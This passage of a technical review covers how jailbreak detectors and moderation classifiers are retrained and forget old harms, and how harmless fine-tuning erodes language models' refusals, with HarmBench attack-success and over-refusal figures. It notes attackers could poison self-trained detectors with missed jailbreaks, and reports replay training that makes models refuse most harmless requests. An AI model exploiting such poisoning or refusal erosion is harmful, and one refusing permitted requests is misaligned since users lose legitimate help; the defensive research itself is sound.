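| Initial human labels and retraining | Fixed detector | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
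|---|---|---|---|
| One month, then weekly | 98.0 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| One month, then weekly on the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0 | 97.8 | – |
| One week, then weekly | 98.0 | 97.5 | 99.8 |
| One week, then monthly | 98.0 | 96.7 | 99.8 |
| One week, then every two months | 98.0 | 96.3 | 99.7 |
| One month, then weekly, with a smaller model | 93.5 | 94.6 | 99.7 |

With only one week of initial labels, self-training did no better than leaving the detector unchanged. The detector retrained on human labels did well on every schedule, so the problem was the self-trained detector's wrong labels, not the lack of data or infrequent retraining in themselves. A detector that starts with too few examples mislabels more new data, and less frequent retraining gives the wording more time to change before the detector has to label it.

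Self-training did slightly better at a false positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, the detector with one week of initial labels improved from 95.5% to 97.3% with weekly retraining, but did not improve with retraining every two months. This detector could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The researchers ran each variation only once, and the fixed detector's score in the main experiment had a margin of error of 2 points, so differences of about a point mean little.

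The result for half the data may not hold for a random half. Piet and colleagues kept the prompts the detector was least certain about, because these seemed most likely to reflect new wording. But the detector is also most likely to label these prompts wrongly, so discarding the rest removed many of the correct labels.

Malware detectors face the same danger. *LFreeDA* (2025) warns that when malware changes severely, a detector that learns from its own predictions can corrupt its own training data, with errors spreading quickly from one round of training to the next.

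Self-training cannot teach a detector that a rule has changed. Piet and colleagues assume that p(y|x) stays fixed, meaning the correct label for a prompt never changes. A self-trained classifier that enforced Meta's old hate speech policy would have kept labelling the newly allowed comments "remove", and each retraining would have added more of these outdated labels to its training data.

People have to supply the new labels in that case, but they need not review the whole archive. Lu and colleagues built a system for Xiaohongshu that judges posts by comparing them with past cases. When a policy is revised, a search by meaning and by keyword finds the cases that the change might affect, and moderators check these and relabel only those whose outcome has changed. A team could do the same with a training archive before its next update, although any affected example the search misses would keep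 its old label.

A new category causes a similar problem. If a guardrail classifies requests for gambling help as safe, self-training will add them to the training data as examples of safe prompts, and the next version may make the same mistake with even more confidence.

The study also assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector. Someone who knew about the weekly retraining could send many jailbreaks that the detector already misses, and each one would become another "harmless" training example. Piet and colleagues included only reusable, human-written jailbreaks that work in a single message. To catch very different attacks, they suggest that analysts add whatever they find through active monitoring to the training data.

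### What a 0.1% false positive rate means in practice

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector wrongly flags 1,000 of every million harmless prompts. At 1%, the rate used in the table above, it flags 10,000. Suppose a service receives 1,000 jailbreaks along with a million harmless prompts. At the 0.1% rate, the self-trained detector would catch 997 of the jailbreaks and flag 1,000 harmless prompts, so about half of its alarms would be false. If the guardrail blocks whatever it flags, those harmless requests go unanswered.

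The rate is a rough estimate. Flagging only about 20 of the dataset's 19,650 harmless prompts would produce a rate of 0.1%, so a few difficult prompts could change it noticeably.

A live service also has to choose its threshold before it sees the traffic. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors that look for jailbreaks in a language model's internal numbers. They set one detector's threshold to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection of instructions, but it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model. JailbreaksOverTime avoids part of this problem because its harmless prompts come from real conversations, but one service's users may write differently from another's.

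Thresholds also go out of date. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested a malware detector whose threshold should have produced a false positive rate of 0.1%. The actual rate was 0.35% in one later month and 0.62% in another, or 3,500 and 6,200 false alarms per million harmless files. With monthly retraining, the rate stayed between 0.03% and 0.19% in every month but one, when it was 0.34%. A team should therefore recheck its threshold on recent harmless traffic whenever it retrains, and watch for a sudden rise in alarms between updates.

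### Choosing which examples people label

When people do have to label data, a team can save effort by giving them only the most useful examples. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google Ads does this. A language model first labels a large number of ads using a written definition, for example of clickbait. The system then clusters the ads labelled "clickbait" and those labelled "benign" separately. Where clusters with different labels overlap, it selects pairs of very similar ads that the model labelled differently. Experts label these pairs. The team uses some of the experts' labels to fine-tune the model and the rest to test it, and repeats the process until the model stops improving.

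The researchers measured agreement between the model and the experts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two labellers each call 5% of ads clickbait. They would agree on 90.5% of ads by chance (0.95² + 0.05²). If they actually agree on 96%, kappa is only 0.58.

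Google compared models trained on roughly 250 to 450 expert-labelled ads with models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowdworkers.

| Model and task | Kappa with crowdworkers' labels | Kappa with selected expert labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3.25 billion parameters, easier task | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion parameters, harder task | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1.8 billion parameters, easier task | 0.24 | 0.25 |
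| 1.8 billion parameters, harder task | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The larger model improved considerably with a tiny fraction of the data, while the smaller one stayed about the same. But the datasets differed in more than how Google chose the ads. The crowdworkers' labels matched the experts' poorly, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.41, and only about 5% of the ads they labeled were violations, compared with about 40% in the expert sets. Krause and Chang do not report a test with a few hundred expert labels on randomly chosen ads, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed to the improvement. They say the labels need a kappa above about 0.8 to beat crowdsourced data reliably.

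The saving in human work is also smaller than the saving in training data. Experts labelled about 650 ads for the easier task and 400 for the harder one, including the ads used for testing. If two experts judged every ad, they made about 1,300 and 800 judgments. At the pace Liu and colleagues describe at Meta, this would still take a few weeks.

Liu and colleagues reduced the number of labels needed by using reinforcement learning, as in RSafe, on three of Meta's moderation tasks. With a few hundred examples, this often matched or beat ordinary fine-tuning on tens of thousands, but it used more computing power. On one task, the model caught 17% of violations at 90% precision when it tried 8 answers per example, and 65% when it tried 64. Rewarding only correct verdicts and the right format led the model to cut its explanations from about 250 words to fewer than 50, so the researchers added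 rewards for length and sound reasoning.

They then looked for the most useful examples in a set of 677. A model answered each one six times, and the researchers kept the 61 on which its answers differed. Training on these 61 gave an F1 of 88, compared with 87 for the full set and 79 for examples the model had always answered correctly. The 61 examples therefore worked about as well as the full set. Finding disagreements requires no labels, so a team could do this first and have its experts label only the selected examples, about a tenth of the set. However, Liu and colleagues already had labels for all 677 and tested the selection on only one task.

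Google's pairs and Meta's disagreements share a weakness when a harm is new, because both methods look for examples on which the model is uncertain. If a model confidently classifies every request for gambling help as harmless, its six answers will agree, and experts will not receive those requests to label. Uncertain examples help a team refine a boundary that the model has already roughly learned. To teach it a new category, someone first has to find a few examples in another way, such as through customers' reports.

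### From a few labels to millions

Once a team has those first examples, it can search for others that resemble them. Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Enhancing User Safety* for search ads that are offensive only alongside certain searches. An ad for a "Night Out Dress" is acceptable by itself but not beside a search for a dress for an eight-year-old's graduation. Such pairs are so rare that people labelling a random sample would see almost only harmless ads and might lose concentration.

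The researchers linked ads with similar images and landing pages in a network. They spread the label from ads that people had marked offensive to closely connected ads, and used the result to find borderline pairs. Human labellers judged several thousand of these pairs, and the researchers trained a large Gemini "teacher" model on those judgements. The teacher then labelled millions more pairs, and a small, fast "student" model learned only from the teacher's labels.

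In a live experiment, the student reduced offensive pairs shown by more than 80% compared with an older classifier at the same false positive rate. Another Gemini model judged the results. Kumar and colleagues gave it a different design from the teacher's to avoid shared mistakes, and in disputed cases a panel of experts agreed with it more often than with individual specialists. Still, related models may make some of the same mistakes. The student also had a better architecture than the old classifier, so the new data does not explain all of the improvement.

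This arrangement is safer than self-training because a stronger teacher model provides the labels and can correct the student's mistakes, though it cannot correct its own. When a rule changes, people have to update the teacher's instructions or training data before it labels anything else. This is easier if the teacher reads a written policy. For *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), an image guardrail, Google had a Gemini model label the training images using detailed policies and a few examples, which removed the need for extensive human labelling. A model used this way could quickly produce new labels from a revised policy, but it could also misread the policy's exceptions, as other classifiers that read policies can.

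Google also has a faster method for urgent cases. *Google Ads Content Moderation with RAG* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that retrieves relevant examples and adds them to a language model's prompt, so the company can enforce a rule against a new pattern of violations within days.

Kumar and colleagues automatically retrain the student on fresh data at regular intervals. Between updates, the teacher labels samples of live traffic to check the student's outputs, and an alert goes off if the student's average score changes markedly. This retraining needs few new human labels, so a team can do it weekly or monthly. Expert labelling is better tied to events, such as a confirmed new harm or a policy revision, because the automatic updates would otherwise train the student on wrong labels until the next scheduled round.

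## Teaching a classifier new harms without losing old ones

Once a team has labelled examples of a new harm, fine-tuning the classifier on those examples alone takes the fewest resources, but it is also the update most likely to make the classifier forget old harms. McCloskey and Cohen first reported this kind of forgetting in neural networks in 1989, according to *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026). Most remedies keep some of the old data, restrict how much the weights can change, or put the new knowledge in separate weights.

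### Why a new harm overwrites an old one

Suppose a classifier adds up points for signs of harm and flags any message that scores above 2. From examples of threats, it has learned to add 3 points for hostile wording. The team then fine-tunes it on fraud. Fraudsters tend to write politely, and the harmless messages in the new data include angry customer complaints, so training lowers the value of hostile wording from 3 points to 1. The change suits the fraud data, but a threat that used to score 3 now scores 1 and is no longer flagged. The new data contained no threats, so training did not penalize the classifier for missing them.

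A real classifier has millions of weights, but the logic is the same. Let L_old and L_new be its loss, a measure of its errors, on the old harm and the new one. The gradient ∇L lists how quickly the loss rises as each weight increases. A training step of size η moves the weights in the direction that reduces L_new fastest, which changes the old loss by approximately

ΔL_old ≈ −η (∇L_old · ∇L_new)

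If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and the step reduces errors on both harms. If they point in opposing directions, errors on the old harm increase. A team that trains only on new data never computes L_old, so it doesn't see this increase. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, call this inability to measure the loss on past tasks the root cause of forgetting. They also say every remedy faces a trade-off, because holding on to old knowledge more firmly can make it harder for the model to learn anything new.

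### Scoring a sequence of updates

To measure forgetting, a team has to retest the classifier on every earlier harm after each update. The table gives invented recall figures for a classifier that learns three harms in turn.

| After training on | Recall on A | Recall on B | Recall on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm A | 90 | – | – |
| Harm B | 81 | 88 | – |
| Harm C | 70 | 80 | 91 |

The final average is the mean of the last row, (70 + 80 + 91)/3 = 80.3. Forgetting on a harm is its best score at any stage minus its final score. *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems* (Senarath and Purohit, 2025) averages this measure over the tasks. Harm A has lost 20 points and B has lost 8, so mean forgetting is 14 points. This mean excludes C, which was learned last and has had no chance to be forgotten. Including C would reduce the mean to 9.3, so two papers' figures are comparable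 only if they treat the last task the same way.

Neither number is enough alone. A classifier that never learned much, with a recall of 50% on all three harms at every stage, would have no forgetting. The final average counts each harm equally. If A made up 80% of the harmful posts on a platform, and B and C 10% each, the classifier would catch only 73.1% of all harmful posts. The team also needs the same table for the false positive rate, since a classifier could keep its recall by flagging more posts, harmful or not.

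### Retraining on everything

The most dependable remedy is to train on all the old and new data together, so that training again penalizes errors on old harms. Ming and colleagues do this at each update of Sangfor's guardrail. If ten harms arrive one at a time, each with a batch of data of the same size, ten full retrainings process 55 batches, compared with 10 for training on each new batch alone. The team also has to keep all its old examples, which may be impossible if users can demand that a platform delete their posts.

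### Replaying a sample

Replay keeps only a small store of old examples. Training then minimises L_new + λL_stored, the loss on new examples plus the loss on stored ones weighted by λ. Developers also use replay to preserve refusals in language models.

Senarath and Purohit tested replay on hate speech with a store of 500 examples. They fine-tuned BERT on posts about five target groups in turn, dividing the store equally among the groups covered so far. Each group had 250 examples after two groups and 100 after five, so protection for any one harm weakens as more are added. They also tried rewording the stored posts by replacing words with synonyms and related terms from Wiktionary, a dictionary that volunteers keep up to date with slang. The table gives accuracy averaged over all five groups after training on the last one.

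| Method | Civil Comments | HateXplain (Twitter and Gab) | YouTube, Twitter and Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 12.9 | 6.7 | 11.8 |
| Replay, three ways of choosing examples | 64.2–65.1 | 15.4–16.7 | 24.8–27.8 |
| Replay with reworded examples | 75.9–76.2 | 46.2–46.7 | 43.3–43.4 |

On Civil Comments, mean forgetting fell from 77 points to about 16 with replay and about 4 with rewording. How the researchers chose the stored examples made little difference.

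The scores without replay look worse than they would on most platforms, because Senarath and Purohit treated "hateful about religion" and "hateful about gender" as different labels and required the model to predict the right one. A model that has just trained on disability will tend to predict a disability label, which is wrong for every post about religion even if the model correctly detects the hate. If the model got all the earlier groups wrong, an average of 12.9% over five groups means it scored 64.5% on the last one. On HateXplain the same calculation gives 33%, the score expected from guessing among that group's three labels.

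AUC, another measure in the study, is less sensitive to this problem. It is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful post higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, averaged here over the labels. On a scale of 0 to 100, random guessing scores 50. On Civil Comments, AUC was 61 without replay, 83 to 84 with it, and 86 with rewording. Replay helped a great deal on both measures, but the extra benefit from rewording was only about 2 points on AUC, compared with 11 on the other measure.

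Rewording the stored posts at random worked about as well as choosing replacement words with a matching meaning. Some of the benefit may have come from giving old posts a larger share of the training data. Repeating the stored posts unchanged would have tested this, but the published comparisons do not include it.

Theoretical work cited in *Learning without Overwriting* (2026) shows that replay can increase forgetting when the data has certain distributions. Even a small replay store also contains real users' posts, so it raises the same privacy problem as a full archive. One alternative, described in *Continual Learning for non-stationary regression via Memory-Efficient Replay* (2026), is to train a second model to generate substitutes for the old examples. For abuse detection, this would mean maintaining a model that generates abuse, and any errors in its output would enter the training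 data.

### Penalising changes to important weights

A team that cannot keep old data can instead record which weights mattered for it. The best-known method, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

where θᵢ* is the value of weight i before the update and Fᵢ is its importance. The importance comes from the Fisher information, which is large if a small change in the weight would noticeably alter the model's predictions on the old data. Suppose λ is 1 and two weights both move by 0.5. If their importances are 10 and 0.1, the penalties are 1.25 and 0.0125, so training will mostly change the second weight.

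EWC stores two numbers per weight and doesn't store any posts. But its importance values describe the model near its old weights, and they become less accurate as the model moves away from those weights. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026) also warns that constraints like EWC's can hinder learning of new tasks. This is most likely when the new harm depends on the same weights as the old one.

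A related approach, distillation, penalises changes in the model's answers instead of its weights. It trains the updated classifier to match the old classifier's output probabilities, usually on the new posts because those are available. If the new posts look nothing like the old ones, this does little to preserve the classifier's ability to detect old harms.

### Freezing the model and adding to it

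The remaining option is to keep the old weights fixed and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Yang and colleagues update AdaptiveGuard with LoRA, a common kind of adapter. LoRA replaces an old weight matrix W with W + BA and trains only B and A, which are thin matrices. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and B and A have an inner dimension of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

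Freezing W protects the original model but not earlier updates. An adapter trained on one harm after another forgets the earlier ones, like any other set of weights. Training a separate adapter for each harm avoids this, but the system then grows with each new harm and needs a way to choose the right adapter for each post. Running several adapters on every post would avoid the choice but slow screening.

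### The 84-task benchmark

In 2024, Omrani and colleagues published a benchmark that compares several of these methods on a long sequence of harms. It has 84 tasks, each a yes-or-no question such as whether a text contains a threat, an insult or sarcasm. The labels follow 15 schemes, and the texts come from 8 sources, including Twitter, Reddit, Wikipedia, Gab and chat dialogues. Models learn 26 of the tasks one after another, in the order the datasets appeared. Omrani and colleagues then test how well each model learns the other 58 from a few examples (16 in the main results).

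The researchers used BART, a small language model, with adapters. In the simplest version, they trained one adapter on each task in turn. In another, BiHNet, a second network receives a numerical summary of a task's texts and generates an adapter for that task. They trained BiHNet without protection against forgetting, with EWC, and with a penalty on changes to the adapters it generates for earlier tasks. As an upper bound, they also trained models on all 26 tasks together.

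They ran the sequence in three orders: the main one, one that kept the datasets in order but shuffled the labels within each, and a completely random one. The table gives average AUC on a scale of 0 to 100. "Final" is the average over the 26 tasks after the whole sequence, and "unseen" is the average over the 58 few-example tasks.

| Method | Final, main order | Final, labels shuffled | Final, random | Unseen, main order | Unseen, labels shuffled | Unseen, random |
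|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, no protection | 51.8 | 76.5 | 67.8 | 76.5 | 75.7 | 83.2 |
| BiHNet, no protection | 61.7 | 75.9 | 71.2 | 77.2 | 78.7 | 81.5 |
| BiHNet with EWC | 67.6 | 75.1 | 65.7 | 76.6 | 77.0 | 81.9 |
| BiHNet with adapter penalty | 79.2 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 80.9 |

Omrani and colleagues report that continual learning improves AUC by up to 17% for the final average and 4% for the average on unseen tasks. Both figures come from comparing BiHNet with and without the adapter penalty in the main task order. Adding the penalty raises the final average from 61.7 to 79.2 and the average on unseen tasks from 77.2 to 81.9.

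Task order changed these gains considerably. The improvement in the final average fell to about 4 points with shuffled labels and 7 points in random order. On unseen tasks, it fell to about 2 points with shuffled labels, and in random order the penalty made the result slightly worse. The penalised model's final average stayed close to 79 in every order, while the unprotected model's varied and was especially low in the main order. EWC helped in the main order but did worse than no protection in the other two. Both methods used the same penalty strength, 0.01, and a different setting might have suited EWC better.

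The scores for individual tasks suggest why order matters so much. The last two tasks in the main order use the same tweets, first to detect offensive tweets and then to detect hateful ones. The single adapter's AUC on offensive tweets was 97.7 after the first task but 39.2 after the second, which means it tended to rank offensive tweets below the others. Tweets that were offensive but not hateful presumably counted as positive examples in the first task and negative examples in the second. This is closer to a rule change than to ordinary forgetting, and no single yes-or-no output could satisfy both tasks. BiHNet receives a summary of the task, so it can classify the same tweet differently for each one, which accounts for some of its advantage. A platform could do this by running the classifier once for each label.

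The 4% gain on unseen tasks is weaker evidence than it seems. A fresh adapter that had never trained on the 26 tasks scored 80.6 on the unseen tasks, more than either unprotected model in the main order and only 1.3 points below the best BiHNet. Much of the gain therefore comes from avoiding the damage done by training without protection. The results also vary considerably between runs. An adapter trained on all tasks together, where task order plays no part, scored 81.6 on unseen tasks in one set of results and 85.3 in another. That difference is almost as large as the reported gain.

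The evidence on retention is stronger, though AUC overstates how well the classifier would work for a user. On offensive tweets, the AUC of BiHNet with the adapter penalty fell from 97.9 to 89.8 by the end of the sequence, while its F1 fell from 81.5 to 14.3. AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks posts, whereas F1 also depends on the threshold for flagging them. The model still ranked offensive tweets fairly well, but its threshold no longer suited them. A team should therefore reset the threshold for every old harm after an update, which requires some labelled examples of each harm even if the training method doesn't.

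### ContiGuard and changing disguises

The tasks in that benchmark require different judgments, but the judgment stays the same when users only disguise familiar abuse in new ways. Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ContiGuard*, studied this case with nine disguises, which alter characters, replace words or surround the abuse with other text. They applied each disguise to both toxic and harmless comments, so that a detector could not succeed by flagging anything disguised. They then kept examples that existing detectors had misclassified. On this deliberately difficult test, Google's Perspective averaged 64.7% accuracy and OpenAI's moderation service 62.5%.

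ContiGuard learns the disguises one at a time with about 2,600 training examples each. It combines three techniques. First, a language model writes notes on each post, suggesting what it may really mean and whether anything in it points to toxicity. The detector turns the post and the notes into lists of numbers, x and a, and combines them as

f = (x + w·a) / (1 + w)

The weight w depends on how much the two lists differ. At w = 0 the notes have no influence on the detector, and at w = 1 they have as much influence as the post. ContiGuard also trains the detector to rely on features that separate toxic from harmless posts. It replays a few stored examples and penalises the new detector for representing them differently from how the old one did.

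The table gives average accuracy over four orders of the disguises. GEM, one of the methods that Kang and colleagues compared, uses the gradient product described earlier to adjust each training step so that the step does not increase the loss on stored examples.

| Method | After the first disguise | After all nine | Range over the four orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 84.2 | 78.3 | 74.1–80.5 |
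| Distillation on new posts | 83.5 | 72.3 | 65.4–76.6 |
| EWC | 84.7 | 79.3 | 75.4–81.8 |
| GEM | 83.9 | 81.0 | 80.2–82.0 |
| Training on everything | 84.1 | 85.9 | 85.5–86.3 |
| ContiGuard | 87.2 | 86.5 | 85.7–87.6 |
| ContiGuard without the notes | 83.1 | 82.0 | – |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 87.2 | 84.7 | – |

ContiGuard finished slightly ahead of a detector trained on all the data, which is surprising for a method meant to approximate full retraining. Its lead came from the notes. ContiGuard was already 3 points ahead after the first disguise, when there was nothing to forget, and without the notes it ended 4 points behind full retraining. A fairer upper bound would be a detector that had both the notes and all the data.

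The notes may also reduce forgetting, because two disguised versions of an insult can look different but produce similar notes. In one example, the detector at first recognised a disguised insult. After training on another disguise, it still caught the first one with notes but missed it without them. Removing the stored examples lowered performance by only 1.8 points, so replay also helped, but less.

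Having a language model write notes on every post is slow and expensive, so Kang and colleagues also tested a version of ContiGuard that drops the notes once the detector is in use and screens about 220 posts a second. They report that it did well on NoisyHate, a collection of real posts with milder disguises. A platform could use this version for most posts and request notes only when the detector is unsure. The published accuracy figures come from evenly balanced data, so they don't show how many harmless posts ContiGuard would flag in ordinary traffic.

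In both experiments, a model trained on everything ended with a higher average on the tasks or disguises it had learned than any model that learned them in sequence from the same information. Its advantage on unseen tasks was less clear, since in Omrani and colleagues' main results BiHNet with the adapter penalty slightly beat both models trained on everything. Training a small classifier on everything is also practical. Omrani and colleagues needed about 12 hours to do it for their 26 tasks. A team that is allowed to keep its data should probably retrain on all of it and turn to the other methods when it has to delete old posts or when full retraining would delay an urgent update. EWC looks like a poor substitute, since it gained only about a point over no protection here and gave mixed results on the 84-task benchmark.

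### Separate experts and a router

If new training damages old knowledge because both use the same weights, a team could give each group of harms its own classifier. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a guardrail, called RouteGuard. Its five small experts cover harmful actions by AI agents, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct, and social risks such as hate speech. A router reads each conversation and decides which experts should examine it. It can choose several, which matters because 35% of the unsafe conversations in the researchers' data belong to more than one category. If it chooses none, the conversation passes as safe. Each chosen expert lists the violations it finds, and RouteGuard combines the lists.

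Developers add a new group of harms by training another expert and leaving the old ones frozen. The experts can be small. With 0.6 billion parameters, the expert on AI agents had an F1 of 94.4 on its own categories, compared with 80.6 for a single guardrail of the same size that covered everything. Increasing the expert to 8 billion parameters did not help. However, the single guardrail did slightly better on non-violent misconduct.

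Mo and colleagues compared the whole system with single guardrails fine-tuned on the same data. In the table, category F1 is the average over 15 kinds of harm, for unsafe conversations only. The new sources are two datasets the researchers kept out of training.

| Guardrail | Safe/unsafe accuracy, familiar sources | Category F1, familiar sources | Safe/unsafe accuracy, new sources | Category F1, new sources |
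|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 89.0 | 70.5 | 81.5 | 19.2 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 88.2 | 68.8 | 84.8 | 28.9 |
| RouteGuard with an 8-billion-parameter router | 89.2 | 71.0 | 87.1 | 30.4 |

RouteGuard's improvement on familiar sources is too small to justify a more complicated system. The improvement is larger on new sources, but all the category scores there are low. RouteGuard is also somewhat bigger than the guardrails it was compared with, because its five experts add 3 billion parameters to the router.

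The more relevant experiment introduced the five groups one at a time. Single guardrails trained on each new group lost much of their ability to name the earlier harms, while RouteGuard kept more of it. But the old experts are only useful if the router still sends them the right conversations, and the router has to change with every addition. Suppose the router sends an expert 95% of the harmful conversations it should, and the expert catches 90% of those it receives. Together they catch 85.5%. If an update to the router lowers the 95% to 80%, they catch only 72%, even though the expert hasn't changed.

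Other systems with routers have this problem. In *SAME*, Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained a model for images and text on eight tasks in sequence. With each new task, the router's choices for examples from the first task moved further from the original ones. Their routers sit inside the model's layers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a guardrail. *Scene-Adaptive Continual Learning for CSI-based Human Activity Recognition with Mixture of Experts* (2026) covers recognising people's movements from wireless signals, but its design is closer to RouteGuard's, with frozen specialists and a separate router. The paper warns that training the router on new data alone can overwrite its earlier decisions, and its system prevents this by replaying a small, balanced sample from every earlier setting.

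Mo and colleagues do much the same. They retrain the router on 20% of the data from all the groups so far, which would be roughly 4,100 conversations once all five are present. They acknowledge that their method still depends on old data. The comparison with single guardrails is also uneven, because those were trained on each new group without any old examples. Senarath and Purohit's results suggest that even a few hundred stored examples can prevent much of the forgetting, so a single guardrail with the same 20% might have come close to RouteGuard. Without that test, it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the experts and how much from replay.

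A router has an advantage over a full classifier because it only has to recognise the general subject of a conversation, which probably changes less than the exact boundary between allowed and banned content. A team could also reduce the risk by sending a random sample of conversations to every expert and checking whether any finds a violation that the router would have missed.

### When the classifier should forget

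All these methods assume the old behaviour is worth keeping, but a rule change makes some of it wrong. If Meta had used EWC to update a hate speech classifier in January 2025, the penalty would have protected the weights that made it remove comments the company had just decided to allow. Distillation would have trained the new classifier to copy the old decisions on such comments. A team can find and relabel the affected posts in an archive or a replay store, but it cannot correct importance scores this way, because each score combines the effects of every old example.

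Separate experts make a rule change easier to contain. The team can relabel the data for the expert on social risks, retrain that expert from its original starting point, and leave the other four unchanged. The router usually doesn't need to change, since the comments are still about the same subject. But if another expert also covers some of the newly allowed comments, for example as harassment, RouteGuard will continue to flag them, because a flag from one expert is enough. The team therefore has to test the changed rule on the whole system, not just on the retrained expert.

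## Keeping a language model's refusals through later training

Developers usually keep training a language model after it has learned to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning it to write better code or summarise documents can weaken its refusals, even if the new data contains nothing harmful. Classifiers forget in the same way, but the loss is easier to overlook in a language model because the later update has nothing to do with safety. Suppose a supplier trains a bank's chatbot in January to refuse requests for help with gambling, then fine-tunes it in March on summaries of German documents. The people working on the March update have no obvious reason to check whether the chatbot still refuses those requests.

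A single update can greatly weaken a model's refusals. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's LLaMA2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it separately on three harmless tasks. The model answered 66% of harmful requests after training on 5,000 school maths problems, and 46% after 10,000 programming tasks. It answered only 6% after 5,000 film-review sentences labelled by sentiment, possibly because a model that has learned to reply with one word seldom writes anything harmful.

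One explanation is that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The model usually continues a reply the way it began, whether with a refusal such as "I can't help with that" or with an answer. Fine-tuning on maths or code teaches the model to start answering at once, so it can undo the refusal without changing what the model knows about harm.

### Three harmless tasks in six orders

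Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of several successive updates. They fine-tuned two small open models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on writing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. They trained an adapter for each task and merged it into the model before starting the next, and they tested all six task orders. The table gives the attack success rate, as judged by another model, on 240 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests.

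| Order of tasks | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of them | 52.1 | 5.8 |
| Code, summaries, science | 76.2 | 43.3 |
| Summaries, code, science | 74.6 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, summaries | 73.8 | 33.8 |
| Science, code, summaries | 62.5 | 27.9 |
| Summaries, science, code | 67.1 | 24.6 |
| Science, summaries, code | 57.9 | 19.6 |
| Mean of the six orders | 68.7 | 33.5 |

Every training order made both models more likely to answer harmful requests, and the effect was largest when science questions came last. On Llama, training on science first raised attack success only to 10.4%, but the two orders that ended with science averaged 47.7%. The same 5,000 science examples therefore weakened refusals far more in a model already trained on other tasks.

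Attack success sometimes fell as a model was trained on one task after another. When Mistral was trained on code last, after science and summaries, attack success dropped from 72.9% to 57.9%. The model may have started refusing some harmful requests again, but it may also have started answering them with code or other text that the judge did not count as harmful.

Successive rounds of training can weaken a model's refusals even when every round covers the same kind of task. When the researchers split 5,000 coding examples into three batches and trained on one after another, attack success rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama. A team that repeatedly updates a model for one purpose faces the same problem.

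The models also refused fewer harmless requests. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, Llama's over-refusal fell from 72.4% to 12.3%, averaged over the six orders. A team that looked only at complaints about unnecessary refusals would have counted the update as a success, even though fine-tuning had also made Llama less likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Replaying refusals or copying the old model

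To protect the refusals, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added a replay buffer of 500 stored examples to each task's 5,000. Of these, 350 were harmful requests with refusals, and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. They then separated two ways of using the buffer, which other methods often combine:

L = L_task + β·L_replay + α·L_distil

L_task is the ordinary loss on the new task. L_replay is the loss on the stored answers, so it trains the model to write the refusals in the buffer. L_distil is the mean squared difference between the scores that the current model and the original model give to each possible next token, and it doesn't depend on whether an answer is right. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 gives four versions of the training.

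The table shows the results after three tasks, averaged over three of the six orders.

| Model and training | Attack success | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-hard | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, original | 52.1 | 13.0 | 4.8 |
| Mistral, no replay | 69.6 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| Mistral, supervised replay | 1.0 | 66.4 | 28.0 |
| Mistral, distillation | 46.7 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| Mistral, both | 7.1 | 60.5 | 17.3 |
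| Llama, original | 5.8 | 72.4 | 4.8 |
| Llama, no replay | 38.3 | 11.1 | 3.5 |
| Llama, supervised replay | 1.2 | 77.2 | 24.9 |
| Llama, distillation | 4.9 | 74.9 | 4.5 |
| Llama, both | 1.4 | 72.3 | 10.5 |

Supervised replay almost eliminated harmful answers, but Mistral then refused two thirds of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard. Distillation kept both models close to their starting behavior, so Llama gave few harmful answers but made a great many unnecessary refusals, while Mistral answered nearly half of all harmful requests.

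The difference comes from the loss terms. Suppose the original model has a 60% chance of refusing a harmful request. The penalty in supervised replay is roughly −ln(p), where p is the probability of the refusal. This penalty is 0.51 at 60%, 0.11 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%, so training keeps pushing the model towards always refusing. The distillation penalty is zero at 60%. It grows if later training lowers the probability to 30%, but it also grows if something raises the probability to 90%, even though that is an improvement over the original model.

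Mistral's remaining faults arose because training that kept its scores from changing on the requests in the buffer also preserved its behaviour on other requests, including the half of HarmBench that it had always answered. The examples themselves were not the cause, since the researchers had filtered the buffer to include only harmful requests that the original model already refused.

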